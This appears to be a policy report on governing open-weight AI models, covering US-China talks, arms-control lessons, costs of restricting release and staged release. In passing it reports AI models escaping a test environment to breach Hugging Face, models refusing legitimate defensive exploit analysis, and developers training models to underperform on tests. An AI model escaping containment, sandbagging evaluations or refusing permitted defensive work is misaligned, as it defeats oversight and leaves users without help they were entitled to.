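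Specialists disagree about how long this will last. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short commentaries, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Beijing has a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it is unclear whether talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models comes from worry about safety or about losing know-how. The motive matters because a government guarding its know-how has no reason to coordinate with a rival.

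The United States also wants open models to spread, provided they are American. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight releases, describes them as having geostrategic value, and leaves the decision to publish to the developer. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" in the same sentence. "Globalist" would leave more room than "robust" for two countries to adopt national rules side by side. In both versions he said that the technology has some bad elements that need careful management.

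The European Union is the only one of the three with binding duties that cover the most capable open-weight models. Its lawmakers nevertheless wrote in the AI Act's preamble that openly licensed models can help research, innovation and growth. Europe has few frontier developers, so it is mostly a user of open-weight models. A common rule close to its own would suit it, because European companies would no longer have duties that their competitors don't.

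Governments without frontier labs mostly ask for access. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In his July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, points out that such offers matter most in countries without a frontier lab, which is most of the world. A published model is the only frontier AI those governments can hold themselves, and a treaty that took it away would have to give them something in return.

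### What the 2026 meetings produced

None of the main diplomatic texts of 2026 restricts the release of weights. The nearest thing to a shared position came from APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes both the United States and China. Its digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July, and their statement encourages members to support open-source models and projects, provided that these have "strong security assurance" during development and use (APEC, 2026). Officials repeated that sentence the next day in a statement on AI development (APEC, 2026).

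That condition is hard for publishers of open-weight models to meet, because they can test a model during development but cannot control how other people deploy it. Taken literally, the wording would favour models offered through hosts that maintain safeguards. The ministers did not say what assurance would count as strong, or who would judge it. They worded almost all of the statement as encouragement and acknowledged that members take different approaches, so the statement is not binding.

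The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi presented it as a response to developing countries and a way to promote AI development and governance. He also called for a global framework of consensus-based rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations. His speech does not bind other countries, and he did not mention giving the new body power to test models or stop a release. Asia Times (2026) reports that China's partners at the conference came mainly from the Global South. Schaefer regards the organization as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and will not be convinced that it is gaining traction until a wider range of countries joins. It could help spread Chinese open models, but it currently has no obvious way to bind American labs.

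At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). The next talks were due in November. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though their subject is broader than that name suggests. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the term AI and uses "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese government's English version uses "AI" throughout.

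The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthrough, though analysts told CBS that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Pre-deployment assessment matters most for open weights, because only an assessment done before a model's release can prevent that release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the talks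 had still not taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The two presidents met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told leaders there that countries must unite to keep technology development open, according to the Associated Press article *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). He also asked Trump to coordinate with China on preventing AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific mechanism.

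An incident channel would help less with open weights than with closed models. If an American company's hosted agents attacked Chinese servers, a call from Beijing could lead the company to shut them down within hours. Nobody can shut down a published model, and its developer may not know about an incident. A warning could still give the other country a few days to patch a flaw or watch for suspicious orders of laboratory supplies.

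The United Nations has taken a slower route. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its remit excludes military uses. It can tell governments how dangerous open-weight models have become, but it can't recommend restricting them. Its findings would still be useful, because a Chinese official may find it easier to accept a threshold from a UN panel than from an American laboratory.

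### Lessons from arms control

Governments have tried to control software, biology and nuclear material by agreement. Their results were very different, and the reasons bear on model weights.

The closest technical match is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, in which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It is a political commitment, and each member decides which exports to allow. In 1998 the members agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Strong encryption was already available free on the internet, some of it written in countries outside the arrangement, and banks and online shops needed it. The members dropped the limit in 2000. They had also exempted software in the public domain from the start, much as American export law exempts published weights today. China has never joined, so a Wassenaar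 rule on weights, even if perfectly enforced, would not cover the country that publishes the strongest open weights.

Controls on encryption faced broad and well-founded opposition because ordinary people needed strong encryption every day and its spread made them safer. Few people need an AI model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, so a control limited to that ability would meet far less commercial resistance.

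The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Almost every country has joined, but there are no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. They had a point, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention still gives governments a shared standard for condemning violators, though it lacks a reliable way to detect them.

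Nuclear safeguards have worked better because inspectors can measure nuclear material. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so its inspectors must be able to detect a discrepancy of that size. Making that material takes large plants that few countries can build. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, countries also get help with civilian nuclear power under the treaty.

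The system has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, and governments then negotiated wider powers of inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

Weights have almost none of the properties that make plutonium controllable. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because the stock shrinks, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Advanced chips are the part of frontier AI development most like nuclear material, because a few companies make them and inspectors could count them. But counting chips only shows who can train a large model, not whether they will publish it. The nuclear system's bargain, in which countries accept limits in return for access, may carry over best. Governments without frontier labs would have more reason to support limits on the most dangerous weights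 if the countries that hold those weights guaranteed them access to safe models.

### A narrow agreement on biological weapons

Since a general rule looks out of reach, several groups have proposed one that covers only the worst dangers. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, limits that no developer should cross whatever the benefit. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 researchers, former heads of state and others signed a wider Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not yet agreed on any, and less than a month remains before that deadline.

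Anthropic said the mandatory tests it proposed in July 2026 would work only if they were global, and that China's ruling Communist Party would therefore have to agree to them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

A red line for open weights could be quite short: no developer may publish a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Governments would then need a test for it, and could start from OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. They would also need to compare novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet, and agree beforehand how large a difference is too large.

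Compliance with such a rule would be easier to check than compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because anyone can download published weights, while a weapons laboratory can be kept secret. American testers could download a Chinese model on the day of its release, run the agreed tests on their own computers and publish the results, and Chinese testers could do the same with an American model. Neither country would have to let inspectors into its laboratories or reveal a closed or military model. The British and American institutes already do most of this when they test Chinese models for hacking ability.

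This check works only after the release. It can show that a government broke its word, and the fear of being caught may make that government more careful with its labs. Stopping a bad release requires testing the model beforehand. Chinese and American labs are unlikely to give unreleased weights to each other's governments, so each country would probably test its own models by a shared method, and the other would repeat the test after publication. A large gap between the results would suggest that the first test was careless or dishonest.

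Sharing biology tests is also difficult, because a good set of questions about making pathogens would help an attacker, and officials will not want to send theirs to a rival. Governments could agree on the method and a few harmless practice tasks, and keep the real questions secret. Countries could still dispute the results when their scores differ. A developer might also train its model to do badly on known tests, which gives governments another reason to keep some questions private.

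China has good reasons to accept. A pandemic that starts abroad would reach it too, and its government can order its labs to comply. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that Chinese officials also have more to gain from a reputation for safety now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. She sees AI safety as a rare subject on which Washington and Beijing may be starting to agree. Chinese companies would lose little business from a biological limit, because hardly any of their customers want that ability.

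Beijing's main reason to refuse is distrust. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would keep tightening its controls. Anthropic's proposal shows why they might think so, since the company asks China to join a testing system and, in the same statement, asks the United States to deny China powerful chips. A limit on releases would also hurt Chinese labs, which depend on publishing their best models, more than American labs that mostly sell access to theirs. Chinese negotiators could reasonably demand that closed models pass the same test before anyone may use them.

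A common rule would appeal to the United States because no American law can stop Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model, while a Chinese order could. The obstacles are largely domestic. Trump has publicly rejected international regulation. His administration has exempted American open-weight models from its own voluntary review, so under a common rule it would have to impose a test that it has so far spared American companies. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

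The two governments could make parallel promises, which would not need Senate approval. They did something similar in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement had no means of verification and required neither side to change what it was doing. A biological limit on open weights would be more demanding, because it would eventually require a government to stop a popular release by one of its own companies.

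Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, a developer in a third country might publish a model that both had forbidden. Countries that export nuclear technology faced a similar problem, and they now generally require full safeguards before selling reactors or fuel to any country that is not a recognised nuclear power. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips could likewise allow large sales only to countries that apply the biological test. This condition would be easier to defend abroad if American and Chinese labs also had to pass the test.

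## What would restrictions cost, and who would bear the cost?

A restriction on releasing open-weight models would affect the few people who mean harm, but also the majority who download the models for ordinary work. Their losses would depend on which models the restriction covers and what they could use instead. The best evidence concerns American businesses, because two House committees spent much of 2026 investigating their use of Chinese models. There is less evidence on how much research would be lost.

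### Research and security work

A researcher who uses a closed model usually sees only the text it returns. With the weights, they can also record the numbers that pass between the model's layers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, relies on this access. The first *International AI Safety Report* says that open weights also make it easier for outsiders to find flaws, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists safety and security research among the main benefits of release. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, says that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

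None of these sources estimates how much research a restriction would prevent. A rule on future releases would still leave researchers with every model already published, and they can develop many methods on older or smaller models. The loss to research would grow over time, as the strongest models began to show behaviour that the published ones lacked. University researchers and small non-profits would bear most of this loss, since staff at Anthropic or OpenAI would still have access to their employers' model weights.

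Security teams would also lose a tool for investigating attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. The company then worked out how the intrusion happened with the help of a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2. This is a single case, and Anthropic could give trusted defenders a version that refuses less. But Hugging Face needed help at once, and it could run GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

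### Prices, private use and concentration

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House committees' report. Each day, Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

A rough calculation shows what a price rise would mean for the assistant. Suppose each exchange takes 1,000 tokens of output, and a restriction forces Airbnb to use a model that costs $10 more per million tokens. The extra cost is

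80,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10 = $800 a day,

or about $290,000 a year. Airbnb could easily pay that. A start-up with the same traffic and little revenue might not, and programs that write code use far more tokens per task than a support chat does.

For Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, having a model to build on matters more than price. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. Without open weights, it would have had to train a model from scratch or depend on companies such as Anthropic, which sells a rival coding tool. Restrictions would therefore most hurt firms whose products compete with those of the closed labs but that cannot afford to train their own frontier models.

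Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, reduced choice and did not stop Chinese cars from spreading elsewhere. The comparison is reasonable for such a ban, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much AI prices would rise. The rise would probably be smaller now than when the essay came out in August, because Amazon has since released Ergo, which scores close to the best Chinese models. A ban on all open weights would also remove Ergo.

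Some users need to run a model on their own machine, whatever it costs. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait tens of milliseconds for a distant server or rely on a connection that may fail. Dahlgren (2024) argues in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* that open models could give the US military more suppliers and help it maintain and secure its systems, though he calls the evidence preliminary and asks for studies that quantify the effect. A model that fits on a drone is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a restriction limited to frontier models would not affect drones at first, but it would affect a bank or ministry that wants to use a frontier model without sending its data to another company.

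Restrictions would also concentrate power. If the strongest models were all closed, a few companies could set their prices, decide who may use them and switch them off. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft and many other companies signed in July, adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Customers can lose a closed model suddenly, as they did in June when an order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline.

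Open weights only partly solve this problem. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warn in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are not a complete solution for making AI more democratic or accountable. About ten companies publish frontier weights, and anyone who runs a large model still needs chips from a few suppliers. But a customer who dislikes one host can move to another and keep using the same model.

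### Would users simply go elsewhere?

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may shift risk without reducing it. Most countries cannot train frontier models. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger would fall by much less than regulators intended.

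Gomes offers three main pieces of evidence for this displacement:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and simple programs let people run many of them at home.
- In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

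None of this evidence measures what users did after a government restricted a model's weights. The smuggling involved chips rather than weights, and although it shows that buyers will break the law to get scarce AI hardware, it does not show how many gave up. Hugging Face grew while the United States let developers publish freely, so its growth cannot be a reaction to a restriction. The Gartner survey comes closest because it involves people ignoring a ban, but employers imposed those bans, and the survey's category includes closed chatbots, which an employee can open in a browser.

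The claim about visibility is also weaker for people who run open-weight models on private machines. Nobody supervises them, so regulators would gain visibility if a restriction pushed them to a closed service. Gomes's prediction fits better when someone moves from an American cloud host to one abroad.

Part of the argument holds without this evidence. If the United States alone stopped its labs from publishing, American companies would keep using Chinese weights, as many already do. If it banned businesses from using Chinese models, most would probably switch to American models, while criminals would keep using Chinese ones. In both cases the restriction would change lawful users' behaviour most. Gomes does not claim that restrictions always backfire, and accepts that they can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

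Gomes would keep weights open and put controls into AI chips instead. Secure modules would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved hardware, and check in with an authority periodically. A chip that failed to check in would lose some functions. Older chips without the modules would stay in use for years. Gomes acknowledges that a government could use such controls to spy on research or cut off its opponents, so he wants several parties to authorise any enforcement. Even then, a clinic that runs a model offline would need a licence that someone else could decline to renew, and so would lose some of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

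### How far do firms and states depend on Chinese weights?

Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees found Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. Downloads don't measure how much a model is used, but DoorDash gave the committees more specific evidence. It said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than trivial ways, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. In a July letter to the company, the committees' chairmen recognised that such models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

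In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee draws a comparison with Huawei's network equipment and warns that a renamed and adapted model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. Anysphere's Composer 2 supports the warning, because the public learned which model it was built on only after an independent developer identified it.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the cost of replacement, because replacing a model means testing and adjusting software and doesn't require work on cell towers. DoorDash said that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. DoorDash has an interest in playing down its dependence, and a power company might find the change harder.

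A company that has downloaded Qwen keeps a working copy whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, but it depends on China for the next version. The House report notes that newer licences require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It also describes heavy losses at Chinese labs, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether the labs' business strategies are viable in the long term. If American companies had to switch away from Chinese models, they might therefore lose less over several years than today's low prices suggest.

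In *Two Loops*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models pose a longer-term danger because they help China put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which then produce data for improving later models. An American ban would not interrupt this process inside China. Airbnb runs its copy of Alibaba's Qwen model on American servers, so its customers' data need not reach Alibaba either.

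The House report makes twelve recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The report also recommends building an American open-weight initiative, setting a standard for documenting where a model came from, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product. The chairmen also want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and to buy their products, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

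The bill of materials directly addresses the tracing problem and costs little compared with a ban. Unlike a ban, which removes a competitor, the subsidies would add one, but taxpayers would pay for them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials discussed a milder measure, making companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage the practice without a new restriction. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September.

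Poorer countries have fewer alternatives to open-weight models. A 2024 study cited by Gomes found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A ministry without such computers can download an open-weight model and adapt it to a local language. If governments took that option away, the ministry would have to send its data to a foreign service or do without.

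But people can use a published model only if they have computing power and a workable interface, and if the model handles their language (Solaiman, 2025, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*). A country with no AI chips gains little directly from a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It gains more from small models that run on ordinary servers, so a general ban would hurt it much more than a limit on a few frontier releases. Even that limit would deprive it of the small models that other developers make by distilling large open ones. Dependence on China is a real disadvantage for such a country too, but the alternative is often dependence on an American company that can cut off access at any time.

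### The dispute of July 2026

These costs became a public dispute after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report of 20 July, describes officials considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models would have to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

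On 24 July, technology companies answered with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights can give American industry a shared foundation, as open-source software did. They said open weights increase competition, let organisations use advanced AI without training it, and give customers control over their data and what they build. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a released model and others cannot easily trace modified copies. But they maintained that defenders need comparable models and that wide scrutiny makes AI safer. They asked the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, avoid premature restrictions, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction.

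More than 200 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and DoorDash. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

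Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which he considers a danger whether or not the government publishes the weights. His other fear is that people will use powerful models in cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He argued that a ban that applied to American businesses would not reduce these risks either, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

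Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers control and, for some uses, strengthen competition. He rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers.

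### Who gains from each position?

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Axios notes that closed labs stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so action against distillation protects its product. Chip controls also weaken its Chinese competitors. A testing requirement would take a smaller share of revenue from a rich lab than from a small one.

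Other facts make it hard to explain Anthropic's whole position as an attempt to shut out competitors, though they don't settle the company's motives. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have helped his company most directly, and he welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing. According to Axios, Anthropic also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI backed a version without either provision. Anthropic itself would have had to comply with the stricter version.

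The signatories of the letter opposing a ban have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and DoorDash saves money by using free weights. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but also publish the weights of weaker ones, and they had little to lose by signing.

The letter is convincing on cost, choice and control, because the House investigation found the same benefits even though its chairmen want less use of Chinese models. It is less convincing on safety, because the fact that researchers can learn a lot from open models doesn't show that every new frontier release makes the public safer.

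Amodei is right that a ban on business use would barely affect attackers, a point that runs against his company's interest. His preference for testing is also sound, but a test with the same rules for open and closed models may not treat them alike in practice. A fair test has to examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, while a closed model can pass with them in place. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it also benefits Anthropic, so an independent body should set the pass mark.

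### The costs of leaving release unrestricted

When a government does not restrict release, people who get nothing from the model bear some of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks and their customers bore the damage, though a limit on weights might not have prevented the attack, because DeepSeek also sells hosted access.

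AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that a frontier model may bring unfamiliar risks, while people increasingly understand the risks of models behind the frontier. If releases go unrestricted, most of the risk therefore probably comes from the newest and strongest models.

A break-even calculation shows how displacement affects the comparison. Suppose a restriction costs users $2 billion a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $500 billion. In money alone, the restriction pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least

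2 ÷ 500 = 0.4 percentage points.

If three-quarters of the danger shifts to equally capable models released elsewhere, the restriction removes only a quarter of the risk it targets. That risk would have to be at least 1.6 percentage points a year to justify the same cost. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But a cheap rule needs to prevent much less harm than an expensive one to be justified, which favours narrow rules when the evidence is poor.

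### Rules that avoid most of the costs

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Effect on deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing any weights | Researchers, small firms, offline users, countries without frontier labs | Delays it until a lab elsewhere publishes |
| Ban on US businesses using Chinese models | Firms that rely on cheap models, such as DoorDash | Almost none |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal and critical systems | Contractors and infrastructure operators | Little, though it protects those systems from flawed models |
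| Test for dangerous capabilities, with weaker models exempt | Developers and users of models that fail | Reduces it where labs must take the test |

A capability test preserves the most because nearly every current use would continue. Airbnb does not need a model that can plan an attack, and an interpretability researcher can learn a great deal from a model that passes. Requiring the test would also spread the burden of caution more fairly, since under voluntary testing careful developers take on work that their competitors can skip. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that after OpenAI had stress-tested gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

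Which capability a rule limits matters as much as where it sets the threshold. A limit on help with making pathogens would affect lawful users little, but a limit on finding software flaws would affect them much more, because defenders such as Hugging Face want that ability. Lawmakers could reasonably set a strict limit for biology and a looser one for hacking.

An exemption for small models would protect start-ups, drones and countries with few chips, but it should not depend on size alone. Epoch AI estimates that small models catch up with frontier abilities within about a year, so a fixed limit on the number of weights would eventually exempt models as capable as those that worry governments now. Giving models a short screening test, and a full examination only if they score high, would tie the exemption to ability. If the government paid for the screening, a university team could publish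 a modest model without hiring a laboratory to prove it is harmless.

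## What can developers gain by releasing a model in stages?

Staged release is a middle course between keeping a model's weights private for good and publishing them on launch day. The developer lets a few people use the model, watches what happens, and then lets in more. It can stop at any point before the weights leave its servers. Staged release needs no new law and can still end in publication, so it restricts lawful users much less than a ban. How much it lowers the risk depends on what the developer learns while it waits, and on whether it would really hold the weights back if the results were bad.

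### The steps between a closed model and published weights

Most staged releases use some of these six steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | What the developer can learn | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, with and without its safeguards | Yes |
| Trusted testers | What outside specialists find that staff missed | Yes, by ending their access |
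| Hosted service | How large numbers of people use the model, and which filters they get around | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model |
| Fine-tuning service | What people want to train the model to do, and how that changes it | Yes, because the changed copies stay on the developer's servers |
| Download for approved users | How the model behaves on other people's machines | Only if nobody passes on the file |
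| Full release | What the public builds with it | No |

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used the second step before it published its Inkling models. According to its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it gave four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for breaches of the usage rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models.

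With a fine-tuning service, customers send in training examples, and the company trains and runs the modified model for them. Thinking Machines argues that this gives users most of the benefits of open weights while letting the company monitor them and cut off their access. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It also accepts that customers can do more harm with a model they can fine-tune than with one they can only send questions to.

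A developer can't reverse a staged release once approved users have the model file, which happens before full release, and it has to trust every one of them to keep the file safe. The stages in which the developer hosts the model aren't perfectly reversible, since a rival can distil a model from its answers, but a distilled copy takes work and is usually weaker than the original.

### GPT-2 and its four sizes

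OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. According to the company's timeline, quoted in the forum post *Staged release*, it published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version once it was released, so OpenAI could not take any of them back, but it learned from the weaker versions before it published the strongest.

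OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. During the nine-month staged release, it watched for such misuse and worked with outside researchers. A Cornell team found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72 but well above the 355-million-parameter version's 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though some could easily have gone unnoticed because model-written text carries no label.

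Several academics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that they could not check its claims without the model. Two Brown University graduates showed how little a delay could achieve alone. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, they published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

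The critics were right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Still, researchers used the waiting time to study detection and misuse, which few people would otherwise have done in advance. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the decision to withhold GPT-2 as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, and did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Supporters of open release distrust staging partly because a temporary stage can become a permanent policy.

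### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried the fifth step with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the files. Meta decided on each application separately and forbade commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights through a file-sharing network with no central server.

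Meta asked websites to remove copies and went on approving researchers, but neither response could undo the leak. Within two weeks, a volunteer wrote software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

A developer that approves people one at a time can control who gets the file first, but not whether those people pass it on. The developer could put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes methods of marking weights, but says developers still struggle to make the marks both hard to notice and hard to remove. Marks might also deter recipients from leaking the file, but they wouldn't stop someone from stealing a recipient's copy.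 Researchers who need to look inside a model can often do so on the developer's computers, without receiving the file.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. Z.ai had built it purely by training GLM-5.2 further. According to the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, rose from 77.2 to 84.5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

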